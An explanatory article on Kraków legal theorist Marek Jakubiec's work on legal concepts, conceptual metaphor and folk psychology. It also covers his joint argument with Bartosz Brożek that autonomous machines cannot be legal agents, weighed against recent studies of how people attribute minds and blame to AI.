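# Marek Jakubiec: a legal theorist's work on law, cognition and artificial intelligence

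## Who is Marek Jakubiec, and where does his work come from?

Marek Jakubiec is a legal theorist who has published from the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, Poland. He studies how people think about law, using ideas from cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, neuroscientists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). He writes mostly about legal concepts, such as "justice" or "intellectual property", and about how people can think about things that nobody has ever seen or touched.

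He has also written two papers on AI with the philosopher of law Bartosz Brożek. In *On the legal responsibility of autonomous machines*, Brożek and Jakubiec (2017) argue that machines cannot, for now, be legal agents, meaning beings that the law can hold responsible for their own actions. In *The black box problem revisited*, Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023) ask whether it matters that nobody can tell how an algorithm reached its decision in a legal case. They find the opacity itself less troubling than many other writers do.

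### The career on paper

Most of the public information about Jakubiec comes from grant files and the publication details of his work. The earliest record is from October 2016, when a Polish journal of legal and social philosophy received an article from him. *Metaphors, law and artefacts* (Jakubiec, 2017) brought the theory of conceptual metaphor into a debate about whether law is an artefact, a thing that people have made. According to that theory, people habitually understand abstract things through more concrete ones, in thought as well as in speech. The byline gives his title as "Mgr", which in Poland marks a holder of a master's degree.

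A grant file from 2017 uses the same title. Poland's National Science Centre (NCN in Polish) registered a project under the number 2017/24/T/HS5/00231, with "mgr Marek Marcin Jakubiec" as its head. The project's aim was to find out how far conceptual metaphor can explain where the legal concepts used in statutes, judgments and scholarship come from.

Its public summary is combative for a grant document. It says that followers of the linguist George Lakoff, one of the theory's two founders, tend to share his conviction that his proposals are absolutely new, and that it seems premature to declare the older, analytic way of studying legal concepts dead. The project's hypothesis was modest. It held that the theory can reconstruct much, but not all, of the process by which legal concepts form, and that it needs changes before anyone can properly call those concepts metaphorical.

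Two longer treatments followed. In *Legal Concepts as Mental Representations* (2021), Jakubiec argues that legal concepts exist in people's heads and not in statute books. In 2022, Copernicus Center Press in Kraków published Jakubiec's Polish-language book *Metaforyczność prawa* ("the metaphoricity of law").

By then he was also teaching the subject. *Legal Reasoning and Cognitive Science* (2022), the University of Ljubljana's programme for a week-long course, lists his 45-minute seminar, "Legal concepts and cognitive science", on 4 February 2022. Two scholars from Bologna, Caterina Villani and Corrado Roversi, had the slots before and after his. Roversi and his colleagues had run experiments on legal concepts, and the book's introduction acknowledges that Jakubiec drew on their work repeatedly.

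The course was part of a European exchange project. The University of Bologna's *RECOGNISE* describes the project as a partnership of six universities, including the Jagiellonian, that ran from September 2020 to August 2023. *Metaphorical Simulation and Legal Reasoning* (Jakubiec, 2023), published in a collection of papers from the same project, applies his ideas about concepts to legal reasoning and reworks a fragment of the book.

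Jakubiec's listed affiliation varies between publications. The Polish article of 2017 lists him at Jagiellonian University and the Copernicus Center for Interdisciplinary Studies in Cracow. The AI paper of the same year lists him only at the university's Department of Philosophy of Law and Legal Ethics, although it lists Brożek at the Copernicus Center as well. His affiliation is simply Jagiellonian University in 2021 and in the article of August 2023, while the AI paper of 2023 lists the university's Faculty of Law and Administration. None of these documents shows where he took his degrees, whether he completed a doctorate, who supervised him or what post he holds now.

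### Brożek and the Kraków projects

Brożek is one of Jakubiec's co-authors, and Jakubiec repeatedly cites his book *The Legal Mind*. The book is an introduction to legal epistemology, the theory of how lawyers know what they claim to know. The Copernicus Festival's short profile, *Bartosz Brożek*, describes him as a professor of law, philosopher and cognitive scientist who has written over twenty books and is the Jagiellonian University's Vice-Rector for Development.

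The department the two men shared in 2017 works on the philosophy of law. The Humboldt Foundation lists legal argumentation, legal logic and legal ontology (the study of what kind of thing law is) among the topics of one researcher in the department. The Copernicus Center hosts interdisciplinary research and, according to the 2023 AI paper, is part of the university. Michał Furman, the paper's second author, lists the Center as his only affiliation. The fourth author, Bartłomiej Kucharzyk of the law faculty, also taught on the Ljubljana course, covering psychological problems in weighing legal evidence.

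Three funded projects supported most of this work. One, "Law & Neuroscience. A New Paradigm in the Philosophy of Law", funded by the Foundation for Polish Science, supported the 2017 AI paper. Another, "Digitalized! Society in the era of digital revolution", funded by the Polish National Agency for Academic Exchange, supported the 2023 AI paper.

The third project, NCN's *The Architecture of the Legal Mind*, funded work that Jakubiec published as sole author. Brożek was its principal investigator. The project addressed a conflict in legal theory. Some scholars believe that judges decide by a hunch, others that they deduce their rulings from rules, and others that legal thinking is entirely a matter of argument. The project proposed that legal thinking arises from an interplay of intuition, imagination and theorising, so each of these accounts might be partly right. Its questions included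 whether anyone can interpret the law without mental simulation (re-enacting experiences in the mind), and how abstract concepts shape decisions that lawyers make unconsciously. Jakubiec's solo publications pursue the same questions, and his 2021 article, 2022 book and August 2023 article all credit the grant.

Jakubiec is the sole author of the two articles on metaphor (2017 and 2023), the 2021 article and the book, all of which concern legal concepts and the thinking that uses them. The 2021 article mentions "autonomous machine" as an example of a concrete legal concept, alongside "vehicle" and "consumer". Both papers that argue about AI are joint work, with Brożek as first author. Neither lists individual contributions, so their arguments belong to all the co-authors, not Jakubiec alone.

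The two papers still share two authors, Brożek and Jakubiec, and the later one repeats the earlier one's account of folk psychology nearly word for word. Others at the Jagiellonian University were also interested in folk psychology. In 2018 the university advertised a two-year scholarship for a doctoral student on a project led by Łukasz Kurek, "The role of folk psychology in analytic legal philosophy", which aimed to uncover what legal philosophers assume about how the mind works.

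### Naturalising legal philosophy

This work rests on a naturalistic view of method. *Metaforyczność prawa* defines naturalising legal philosophy, in the most general sense, as taking account of what the empirical sciences have found. For example, a traditional legal philosopher studying the concept of a "claim", such as a creditor's claim to repayment, would look at how statutes and judgments use the word and which consequences follow from it. A naturaliser would also ask what goes on in a lawyer's mind when she thinks about a claim, and would expect psychologists to help answer that question.

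Jakubiec gives a simple argument for doing this. Legal thinking is a kind of human thinking, so if cognitive science offers the best available knowledge of human thinking, legal philosophers should use it to update their theories of legal concepts. He adds that where people have studied the same phenomenon both with and without experiments, the theory based on experimental findings takes priority. He calls it irrational to look at the data and still hold a different position.

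That is a strong rule, but its reach depends on what counts as "the same phenomenon", and Jakubiec limits it. Even if psychologists knew exactly how a brain processes the concept of a claim, they would still not know what role the concept plays in legal inferences, how it has changed since Roman law, or what it means within a particular legal system. For those questions he turns to legal history and the study of legal practice. So the science supplements the older theories without replacing them, and he denies that his view reduces law to psychology.

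He disagrees on this point with the founders of the theory he uses, Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who have presented cognitive science as a revolution in philosophy. The introduction to the book rejects such declarations. It quotes Johnson's view that empirical research on cognition should significantly affect how people understand legal concepts, then notes that whether he is right is a question for the philosophy of law.

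A more awkward problem is that the science is unsettled. Jakubiec concedes in the 2021 article that different psychological theories would yield different naturalised theories of law, and that it is unclear which to accept. According to the book, the evidence is also unsettled for embodied cognition, the research programme he relies on most, which holds that thinking draws on perception, movement and bodily experience. Many experiments support it, but some results count against it, and researchers have had trouble replicating others. This weakens the rule of preference in practice, because advice to follow the experiments is much less useful when a legal philosopher has to choose between two camps of psychologists.

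### Folk psychology and its two levels

The AI papers also rely on the concept of folk psychology, the everyday practice of describing, explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires, intentions and the like. It takes no training. Someone who says "she left early because she wanted to miss the traffic" is using folk psychology. It also includes generalisations about people, such as a parent's remark that tired children pick fights.

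Brożek and Jakubiec distinguish two levels. The phenomenological level is the set of concepts that people knowingly use, such as belief, desire, intention, hope and fear. The architectural level consists of the hidden mechanisms that let people acquire and apply those concepts.

A murder trial can illustrate both levels. A man has run over his business partner, and the court must decide whether he meant to. The prosecutor proves that he had just discovered the partner's fraud and that he sat in the car park for an hour with the engine running. Everybody in the courtroom can infer that he believed his partner had cheated him, wanted revenge and intended to kill. All of that takes place at the phenomenological level, and criminal law has built its own vocabulary on it, including *mens rea* (the "guilty mind"), "knowingly" and "maliciously". The architectural level is whatever happens inside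 a judge's head to make an hour of waiting look like a plan. The judge cannot observe that process, only its result, which is that the man's behaviour makes sense to her.

Brożek and Jakubiec draw on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt for a scientific account of part of this mechanism. In his model, a moral judgement comes first, as a quick and effortless intuition, and reasoning usually follows to support it. Children pick up their culture's intuitions largely by imitation and practice. Haidt links this learning to circuits in the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that also help people learn movements. This link would explain why a practised social judgement feels as automatic as a practised movement. If Haidt is right, a judge may condemn the driver before she has reasoned about him.

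Yet she could not put that into her ruling in place of a finding on intent. People can hold each other responsible only in terms of intentions, goals, beliefs and free will, so they describe even acts produced by unconscious processes as free and deliberate. Brożek and Jakubiec think that nobody could follow a criminal code that replaced "intention" with a description of brain activity, as a radical naturaliser might want, however good the science behind it. In their view, science can explain why people talk about intentions without giving lawmakers a reason to stop using the word.

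Concepts differ between cultures. Brożek and Jakubiec cite a 1994 study by the psychologists Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng, who compared how newspapers explained mass murder. Chinese reporters in *The World Journal* pointed to the gunman's circumstances, such as his recent job loss and his conflict with his supervisor. American reporters in *The New York Times* pointed to his character, writing that he "had a short fuse" and was "mentally unstable". Brożek and Jakubiec conclude that Asians tend to explain behaviour by situations and Westerners by personal traits. Press coverage of a few crimes is limited evidence for a claim about whole continents, but it does illustrate that two groups can condemn the same kind of act and explain it differently.

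In 2023, Brożek and three colleagues kept the two levels but argued that, while culture shapes the concepts, at least some of the mechanisms underneath seem to be inborn, in particular a spontaneous habit of sorting events into those with physical causes and those that somebody intended. An inborn habit may not change over generations the way culturally learned concepts can, and they call it extremely difficult to say whether people could ever come to see an algorithm as something that makes decisions.

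## How does he think the mind handles legal concepts?

In most of his solo work, Jakubiec tries to explain what happens in people's minds when they think about things like a claim, a duty or a corporation. In the 2021 article, his fullest statement in English, he argues that legal concepts are mental representations, things in the mind that stand for an object, event or idea. Cognitive scientists commonly treat concepts this way, while legal theorists mostly look for them in statutes and in the way lawyers talk.

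### Objects, concepts and words

Jakubiec distinguishes between objects, concepts and words, which lawyers tend to conflate. Objects are whatever the law deals with, either physical things such as vehicles or human inventions such as ownership. Concepts represent those objects in the mind. Words name the objects and get their meaning from the concepts. Words also help people build concepts, so he describes the arrangement as a feedback loop. For example, a law student who first hears the word "easement" (a right over a neighbour's land, such as a right to cross it) has only a rough idea of what it is. Her idea improves as she uses the word and her teacher corrects her.

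On this account, a statute contains the word "claim" but not the concept of a claim. Jakubiec defends this view against three alternatives he takes from the legal philosopher Dietmar von der Pfordten.

- **Nominalism** reduces concepts to words. Jakubiec replies that "law", *Gesetz*, *diritto*, *droit* and *prawo* all express one concept, so it cannot be identical with any of them. The example is a little careless, because *Gesetz* usually means a statute, but the argument needs only one good pair of synonyms.
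- **Idealism** treats concepts as referring to entities that exist independently of minds and of the natural world. Jakubiec finds such entities too strange to accept, because it is unclear how they exist or how anyone could get access to them.
- **Realism** identifies concepts with things or their properties. Here he borrows von der Pfordten's reply that somebody can learn the concept of law from H. L. A. Hart's famous book on it and still not know any law.

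The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross posed a harder problem in 1957. He imagined a tribe in which anyone who eats the chief's food is "tû-tû", and anyone who is tû-tû must be purified. The tribe could drop the word and say that anyone who eats the chief's food must be purified. Ross thought "claim" works the same way. Lawyers say that a loan creates a claim and that a claim requires payment, but they could leave out the claim and say that a loan requires payment. He concluded that such concepts refer to nothing and have no meaning of their own.

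Jakubiec objects that Ross discussed concepts as if they were words, but he does not try to settle whether Ross was right. Distinguishing words from concepts helps here because deleting "claim" from a rule shows only that the rule can do without the word. A lawyer may still need some representation of a claim to think about debts.

He also uses the distinction to divide up the work of legal philosophy. The American jurist Roscoe Pound contrasted law in books, the rules as written, with law in action, the rules that people follow and enforce. Jakubiec adds "law in mind", which cognitive scientists can help explain. He says the other levels are no less relevant, but he calls this one the most fundamental because there would be no law without human brain activity. That claim is weaker than it sounds, since cell biology would be even more fundamental by the same test.

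### Cats and claims

To explain how these representations work, Jakubiec starts from mental simulation, a theory associated with the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. It holds that people think about a thing by unconsciously re-enacting their past experience of it. Thinking about a tree reactivates parts of the brain involved in seeing, and thinking about a telephone, parts involved in hearing. In *Metaforyczność prawa*, Jakubiec gives the example of a cat, saying that to think about one is, in a sense, to meet one again.

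This works badly for a claim. A lawyer may remember lending money or writing a letter of demand, but she has never seen or touched the claim itself. Jakubiec calls a concept abstract when it represents something that is not a material object. Being abstract is different from being general: "thing" is much more general than "car", but it is still concrete because every thing, in the relevant sense, is a material object.

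An older theory, held by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and others, seems to avoid the problem. According to this theory, the mind works with amodal symbols, which are not tied to any of the senses. The symbol for a cat need not resemble a cat any more than the word "cat" does. The theory looks promising for law because there is nothing that a symbol for duty could resemble. Jakubiec suspects that legal philosophers have tacitly assumed something like it.

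His main objection is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad formulated in 1990. A person who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese could never learn what any word means, because every entry leads only to more Chinese words. A mind that contained only arbitrary symbols would be in the same position, so at least some symbols have to get their meaning from perception and action.

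Amodal theories have difficulty explaining how concepts get any meaning, while embodied theories have difficulty explaining abstract concepts. Jakubiec favors a moderate embodied theory that allows for some amodal representations.

### How a court comes to be "higher"

Jakubiec proposes that people use conceptual metaphor to think about legal concepts. When people say that someone broke the law, they treat the law as a solid object, like a branch. The mind applies some patterns of inference about solid objects (the source domain) to the law (the target domain). The resulting representation resembles a branch and not the law, so Jakubiec calls it "quasi-analogical". In the 2023 chapter, he calls the process metaphorical simulation. People cannot re-enact an experience of law, so they re-enact experiences of concrete things and use those to think about law.

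He thinks ordinary simulation is enough for concrete legal concepts. For an abstract but specific concept, such as "contract between Smith and Kowalski", people can simulate how the two parties interacted, with help from legal language. Metaphor matters most for concepts such as "justice" or "intellectual property", which are not tied to any particular scene.

The "higher" court is one of the book's examples, and the 2023 chapter sketches how it works. The steps, with some details filled in, are roughly these:

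1. Human beings have upright bodies, so everyone has a lifetime's experience of up and down. Children also look up at the adults who tell them what to do.
2. People come to think of whatever is more important as higher.
3. Lawyers think of courts and rules in the same way. An appeal court is above a trial court, a supreme court is at the top, and a higher-ranking act overrides a lower one.
4. Inferences about height now apply to courts. If the supreme court is above the appeal court and the appeal court is above the trial court, then the supreme court is above the trial court. Two courts cannot each be above the other.

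Anyone who has stacked boxes can follow the last step without legal training. But the metaphor of height gives lawyers only an ordering, and they have to learn the rest of the concept elsewhere. For example, they learn from the rules of procedure whether an appeal court may hear new witnesses and how long the losing party has to appeal.

Jakubiec expected a limit of this kind from the start, as the hypothesis of his 2017 grant in NCN's *Popularnonaukowy opis badań* shows. The book therefore tests the theory on cases such as causation, crime, justice and the corporation, which he chose because metaphor explains some of them better than others.

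The word "representation" also poses a difficulty. A representation normally stands in some relation to the thing it represents, and Jakubiec concedes that it is hard to speak of representation in this strict sense when the thing does not physically exist. He treats law as an abstract artefact, and in the 2017 article on metaphors and artefacts he argued that analysing legal concepts matters for theories of what law is. But calling law an artefact does not explain how a brain can stand in any relation to it, and in 2021 he set aside the metaphysical dispute about abstract objects.

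### Are the metaphors any use to lawyers?

Jakubiec thinks that studying metaphors can help lawyers interpret the law. His example is intellectual property, which borrows from the ownership of physical things. A court that notices the metaphor might conclude that the legislator meant to put creators' rights ahead of users' rights, and could rely on this when a provision is unclear. But he cautions that a court could often reach the same conclusion without thinking about metaphors, and that a common metaphor is not necessarily the right one to reason from.

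The Polish legal theorist Robert Piszko rejects this kind of interpretation in *Krytyczna analiza tezy o przydatności idei metafory konceptualnej w wykładni prawa* (2024). He criticizes Sylwia Wojtczak and her co-authors and never mentions Jakubiec, but some of his arguments also apply to Jakubiec.

Piszko argues that the metaphors in statutes are dead. Whatever its origin, an expression like "fixed price" has a settled legal meaning, and lawyers read it as they would an idiom. Wojtczak and her co-authors also find metaphors such as "a price is an object" and "criminal proceedings are a relay race" in Polish codes, and he sees nothing in their method that would separate legally justified mappings from absurd ones.

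His best example is a hacking case. A Polish provision punishes people who obtain information by breaking through its electronic protection. The court held that nobody can break through protection that does not exist, and it cited a dictionary definition of the verb. Wojtczak thought this explanation was insufficient and added a metaphor in which breaching electronic protection is breaking a physical obstacle. Piszko replies that the court had already justified its decision and that the extra premise played no part in its reasoning.

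This is a strong objection to using metaphors as legal arguments. Jakubiec concedes much of it in his hedges, because a metaphor adds little to a justification if the court could reach the same result without it. The objection is much weaker against his psychological theory, because Piszko treats the court's stated reasoning as a guide to how lawyers think, while Jakubiec believes that most legal thinking is unconscious and would never appear in a judgment. Piszko also allows that metaphor might be useful in research on legal reasoning and in explaining rulings to non-lawyers.

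However, this defence also weakens Jakubiec's own evidence. If a judge's written reasons are poor evidence of what happens in her head, so are the idioms in a statute. Lawyers might say "higher court" out of habit, without simulating anything. Linguistic analysis alone cannot rule this out, and it is the book's main method, supplemented in some cases by experimental results.

### What the experiments cover

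The evidence for simulation is much better for concrete concepts than for legal ones, but even for concrete concepts it is mixed. *Metaforyczność prawa* cites two critical studies. Montero-Melis and colleagues (2022) found that people do not need the brain's motor system to keep action verbs in working memory. Papesh (2015) questioned the reliability of a well-known effect in which people respond faster when their own movement matches the one a sentence describes.

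Jakubiec relies on other people's experiments when he writes about legal concepts. He cites a 2017 study by Roversi, Pasqui and Borghi on how legal concepts are grounded, but his 2021 article and 2023 chapter give neither its design nor its numbers. For the idea of a "higher" court, he cites general research on vertical position, including a 2005 paper by Thomas Schubert on height as a symbol of power.

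He relies most on a 2011 experiment by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, who described a city's crime problem to some readers as a beast and to others as a virus. The description affected which solutions the readers preferred. Again, Jakubiec reports no sample size or effect size. He nevertheless infers that the way a case is presented affects judges' decisions, and that public opinion about law is relatively easy to manipulate through metaphor. Both may be true, but an experiment about crime policy is weak evidence for a claim about judges.

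None of the results he describes shows that lawyers simulate height when they think about a higher court. Researchers could test this directly by showing lawyers the names of two courts, one above the other on a screen, and timing how quickly they identify the senior one. If they were slower when the senior court appeared at the bottom, that would be some evidence for his view. He reports no experiments of his own in the article or the chapter, but he proposes several in the book.

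Jakubiec is more worried about language. He finds it odd that Lakoff and Johnson, who take most of their evidence from linguistic expressions, give language such a small role in thinking. In newer theories by Guy Dove and Anna Borghi, words are part of abstract thought. This seems especially plausible for law, since people learn what an easement is from teachers and textbooks. But the more legal thinking depends on language, the more the lawyer resembles the person with the Chinese dictionary, and the grounding problem returns.

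He responds with pluralism, treating metaphor theory as one tool among several. That is sensible, given that he also thinks the theory lists mappings without explaining how the mind carries them out. But pluralism makes his account harder to test, because whenever metaphor fails to explain a concept, he can say that language explains it instead.

### The tension problem

These difficulties are part of a more general one. Jakubiec (2022), in *Between Legal Philosophy and Cognitive Science*, describes a "tension problem" that arises from three beliefs:

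1. Legal philosophers should naturalise their subject.
2. Contemporary cognitive science is not a source of proper knowledge, and so cannot be what they naturalise it with.
3. Contemporary cognitive science is the best available source of knowledge about how the mind works.

The second belief comes from the state of cognitive science, which has many competing research programmes. Jakubiec denies that there is any single scientific view of human cognition.

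The three beliefs are logically compatible, because the best available source can still be a poor one, but they are in tension in practice. The first two together are a reason to wait until the science improves, while the first and third are a reason to go ahead with the science available now.

Jakubiec thinks legal philosophers should judge the importance of cognitive science by looking closely at its current disputes. He uses research on abstract concepts as a case study and concludes that it affects philosophical theories of legal concepts, but only to a limited extent. This approach is more useful than ignoring the science, and it avoids overstating the science's importance. But it is demanding, because legal philosophers would have to follow disputes in another discipline well enough to know which findings are likely to last.

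### Concepts as roles in reasoning

If psychologists agreed on how the mind handles concepts, the tension would disappear. That would not satisfy inferentialists, who think a concept is its role in reasoning. On their view, someone has the concept of a claim if she knows that a loan creates one, that payment ends it, and so on, whatever she pictures when she thinks about it.

In *Autoreferat*, a summary of his own research, Maciej Dybowski (2026) sets out a theory of this kind, describing a legal concept as the sum of all its expressible past, present and future uses in inference. The theory comes from his book *Pojęcia w prawie* ("concepts in law"), which builds on the work of the American philosopher Robert Brandom. Dybowski wants to explain how people can use a concept correctly or incorrectly, and he looks to the practice of giving and asking for reasons. The summary does not mention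 Jakubiec, although it describes a chapter on the problems that concepts raise in Polish legal theory.

An obvious objection to Jakubiec is that a simulation is an event in someone's brain, which cannot make her use of the word "claim" correct. If two lawyers disagree about whether a claim survives the debtor's bankruptcy, scanning their brains will not show who is right.

In the 2021 article, Jakubiec briefly answers an earlier version of inferentialism, which he attributes to Giovanni Sartor. He says that it concerns the functions of concepts rather than the concepts themselves. Since he already leaves a concept's role in legal inference to other methods, much of the disagreement is about what to call a "concept".

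One real difference remains between Dybowski and Jakubiec. Suppose one lawyer thinks of a claim as an object in her hand, another thinks of it as a rope tied to the debtor, and they reach the same conclusion in every case. Dybowski would say they share a concept, while Jakubiec would say they have different representations, which he expects because he thinks metaphorical processing can vary from person to person. Courts depend on lawyers sharing concepts in Dybowski's sense. Jakubiec says that language makes law communicable, but he does not explain how lawyers with such different representations come to agree on what follows from a claim.

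## Why does he argue that machines cannot be legal agents?

In Jakubiec's theory of concepts, law depends on what people are able to think, and he and Brożek use a similar idea in their 2017 argument about robots. That February, the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" and have to make good any damage they caused. Brożek and Jakubiec argue that a parliament could easily write such a rule, but that it would not work because people do not see a machine as the author of what it does.

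They define an autonomous machine as an artificial agent that responds promptly to its surroundings, controls its own actions, pursues goals and runs continuously. These are minimum requirements, so their conclusion also covers machines that can learn, talk or display a personality.

A delivery robot could meet this definition. Suppose one has learned its routes from experience, takes a new shortcut across a pavement and breaks a pedestrian's wrist. Nobody was steering it, the delivery company had maintained it properly, and its engineers could not have foreseen the shortcut. The pedestrian wants somebody to compensate them for the injury.

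### Never, or whenever the law likes

Restrictivism is the view that machines can never be legally responsible, however clever they become, because they lack something that responsibility requires. Restrictivists usually point to free will, intention, autonomy or consciousness. They would tell the pedestrian to look for a careless human, and if there is none, the pedestrian may have to bear the cost herself.

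Permissivism is the view that the law is a flexible tool, so a legislator can make anything a legal person, even a stone or a comet. History gives this view some support. Legal systems have often denied legal personhood to slaves and children, and New Zealand has granted it to the Whanganui River. On this view, a statute could make the robot itself owe the pedestrian compensation.

Brożek and Jakubiec use an argument from the legal theorist Jaap Hage against restrictivism. Hage thinks that people attribute intention and free will to one another, and that restrictivists mistake them for things that exist independently of what anybody thinks. People assume a colleague meant what he did unless something suggests otherwise, such as a threat. They don't test him for real intentions before blaming him. If intention is an attribution, people could attribute it to machines too.

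Hage then asks whether holding a machine liable would do any good. It might change how the machine behaves, influence others, or satisfy people who want wrongdoers to bear the consequences. A judgment against a simple delivery robot would not change that robot's behaviour, although its programmers might make the next version more careful. A more advanced robot might take the risk of liability into account when planning a route, and Hage thinks holding that robot liable would make sense. He leaves open whether making programmers or users liable would work better. He also concedes that the robot's liability might satisfy nobody, since most people do not believe that machines are real agents, a point close to what Brożek and Jakubiec argue.

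Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, writing in the same issue, agree that the law could make a robot a legal person, but they fear abuse. The delivery company might set up each robot as a separate legal person with almost no money, so the pedestrian would win her case but collect nothing. They cite the International Tin Council, which a group of states used to try to corner the world tin market. When the price collapsed, the Council became insolvent, and its creditors could not recover their money from the states.

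In *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, Waltermann (2021) answers this worry by pointing out that a law could make the robot and the company liable together. Tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs, already lets some victims claim the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers. That would protect the pedestrian, but the robot's own liability would make little difference because she would claim directly from the company.

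Brożek and Jakubiec object that Hage and Bryson's group limit permissivism only by asking about consequences. They think there is an earlier obstacle, and their argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A law works only if the people under it can understand it.
2. People understand responsibility through folk psychology, in terms of beliefs, intentions and the like.
3. Folk psychology does not treat a known machine as the author of its acts.
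4. So, in Pound's terms, a law that made machines responsible would stay law in books and never become law in action.

### Does the law have to make sense to everybody?

To support the first premise, Brożek and Jakubiec appeal to the common view that rules which nobody observes or enforces hardly count as law. They note that even Hans Kelsen, who treated law as a system of pure "oughts", thought that a legal system is binding only if it is by and large effective. They add that a law can be effective only if people can understand it.

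They give tax law as an example of law that is hard to understand, since people often turn to an adviser for help with it. The example poses a problem for their argument, because governments collect a great deal of money under tax rules that few taxpayers could explain. A law can evidently work if officials and advisers understand it.

The premise is more convincing for what they call fundamental institutions, such as legal responsibility. A taxpayer can hire somebody to fill in her return, but she cannot consult an adviser before every act that might be a crime.

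### Criminal law without intentions

In the thought experiment that accompanies the second premise, the Solemn Party of Eliminative Materialism (SPEM) wins an election. Eliminative materialists hold that beliefs and desires do not exist and that a mature science of the brain will no longer include them. SPEM therefore removes words for such states from the statute book. An offence now requires elevated blood pressure in the prefrontal cortex and three other parts of the brain, instead of intention, recklessness or negligence. A person who acted in self-defence escapes liability if her oxytocin level is elevated.

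Brożek and Jakubiec expect chaos. Some of the absurdity comes from SPEM's choice of measurements, but better measurements would not solve the problem, because people use the criminal law to decide what to do and cannot check their own prefrontal cortex before hitting someone.

Jakubiec and Janik (2017), in *Folk Psychology and Law*, give a more theoretical version of the argument. They distinguish between eliminating a term from science and eliminating it from everyday speech. In both cases they think the test should be whether the term is useful, but scientists need terms that support generalisations, while everybody else needs terms that help people communicate. Astronomers, for example, can do without the idea that the sun rises, but hikers can still agree to meet at sunrise. So even if neuroscientists gave up "intention", judges would have no reason to follow them.

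The legal philosopher Katrina Sifferd warned that if folk psychology is a poor theory of what goes on in people's heads, criminal courts may be bad at deciding who is guilty. Jakubiec and Janik reply that legal concepts exist to regulate behaviour efficiently, not to describe reality. But a concept can be easy to use and still pick out the wrong people, and a court that convicts the wrong people is not regulating behaviour well. Their reply shows that lawyers will keep the word "intention", but Sifferd was asking whether it leads them to the right verdicts.

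They say, however, that legislators would be justified in rewriting the law if most of society came to accept eliminativism. So the case for changing the law depends on public acceptance, as it does in the paper on robots.

A bigger problem is that the second premise is too broad. The legal terms that Brożek and Jakubiec cite, such as *mens rea* and "maliciously", come from criminal law. The pedestrian wants compensation, which the law often grants regardless of anyone's state of mind. In many places, a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if he was careful. SPEM's failure shows that a legal system needs the concept of intention, but not that every rule about liability depends on it.

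### Mr Y

The third premise also rests on a story. Mr Y is intelligent, likeable and helpful. He behaves with dignity when his hot-headed employer mistreats him, and his friends sympathise. Then they learn that he is an android. His algorithms read faces, calculate a suitable reaction to every encounter, imitate pain and sorrow, and hide that he is far better than people at chess.

Brożek and Jakubiec believe that most people would now treat him differently, seeing no reason to pity him, since he feels nothing, or to thank him, since he sacrificed nothing by helping. He would be no more blameworthy than a falling stone that injures a passer-by.

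The story stipulates that Mr Y is "a purely deterministic device" and feels no pain, so anyone who accepts this description has already accepted most of the conclusion that the reader's intuition is meant to supply. The story also fits poorly with the paper's own view that human acts count as free and deliberate even when unconscious processes produce them. People do not stop blaming a friend when they learn how human beings work, so Mr Y's friends must be reacting to the fact that he is a machine. Experiments would be needed to show whether real people react this way.

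Brożek and Jakubiec cite two psychological studies. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people who watched simple geometrical shapes move about spontaneously described the movements as intentional. Brożek and Jakubiec answer this apparent counterexample by saying that nobody would go on ascribing goals to a rectangle beyond an isolated episode. In the second study, published in 2006, Sandra Okita and Daniel Schwartz found that young children were eager to see robots as living, intelligent agents, and older children less so. Brożek and Jakubiec infer that growing up in a culture teaches people to exclude robots from the class of intentional agents. But the study used entertainment robots, and the older children may have correctly learned that these toys are not living, intelligent agents.

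### What people now ascribe to machines

Researchers have since asked adults such questions about machines that can hold a conversation. A survey described in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 67% of 300 US residents attributed some level of consciousness to ChatGPT. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes the same result more cautiously, as a willingness to attribute "some possibility" of consciousness. It also cites a 2023 study in which most users were willing to attribute at least some consciousness to a robot vacuum cleaner, so people may attribute consciousness to machines rather easily.

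The survey's other finding matters more for Mr Y. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the more often people used ChatGPT, the more experience they attributed to it. They knew it was a machine, so some of Mr Y's friends might also still see a mind in him after learning what he was. The correlation does not show that use causes the belief, since people who already see a mind in ChatGPT may enjoy talking to it more.

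*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reviews research on how people perceive machines and concludes that they see some mind in AI systems, but less experience (the capacity to feel) than agency (the capacity to act). In one study it covers, participants rated ChatGPT higher on both after seeing three short prompts and its replies. The finding that people see less experience than agency supports Brożek and Jakubiec's argument a little, because they regard the capacity for emotion as part of the everyday idea of an agent, though not the only part.

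The evidence on blame is harder for them to accommodate. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people judged a scenario that involved a human user and an AI system. They rated the AI as more of a cause than the user, more blameworthy, and better able to foresee the outcome, with an average foreseeability rating of 67.9 against 38.1. The sample was small, and a different scenario might have shifted the blame.

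However, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, summarises several other experiments with similar results. In one, participants assigned relatively similar blame and mental states to a human, a group and a robot run by AI. In another, based on publicised AI failures, participants attributed more wrongness to the AI when there was a moral violation, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it.

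The people in these experiments knew they were judging a machine, and many blamed it anyway, so the third premise now looks doubtful as a general claim. But marking a machine as blameworthy on a questionnaire takes less commitment than accepting a court's judgment against a robot, and someone might do it in the same spirit as cursing a printer.

Who should pay also seems to be a separate question from who is to blame. In another study that the mock-juror paper cites, respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines had caused, and expected developers to pay more. The pedestrian might well blame the robot but expect the company to pay.

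### Corporations and a river

Brożek and Jakubiec argue that corporate liability has no relevance to whether machines can be legal agents. Courts hold corporations liable even though a corporation has no intentions of its own, but they say the law does this for convenience. When a patient catches an infection in hospital, nobody may be able to say whose lapse caused it, and the hospital has more money than a nurse. They argue that a corporation's acts always trace back to some person's acts, which makes its liability "a kind of 'prosthesis'" for ordinary responsibility. They point out that Germany does not allow criminal proceedings against legal persons at all, and that France and Poland require prosecutors to identify the individual who acted on the corporation's behalf. In their view, an autonomous machine's acts would not trace back to a person's in this way.

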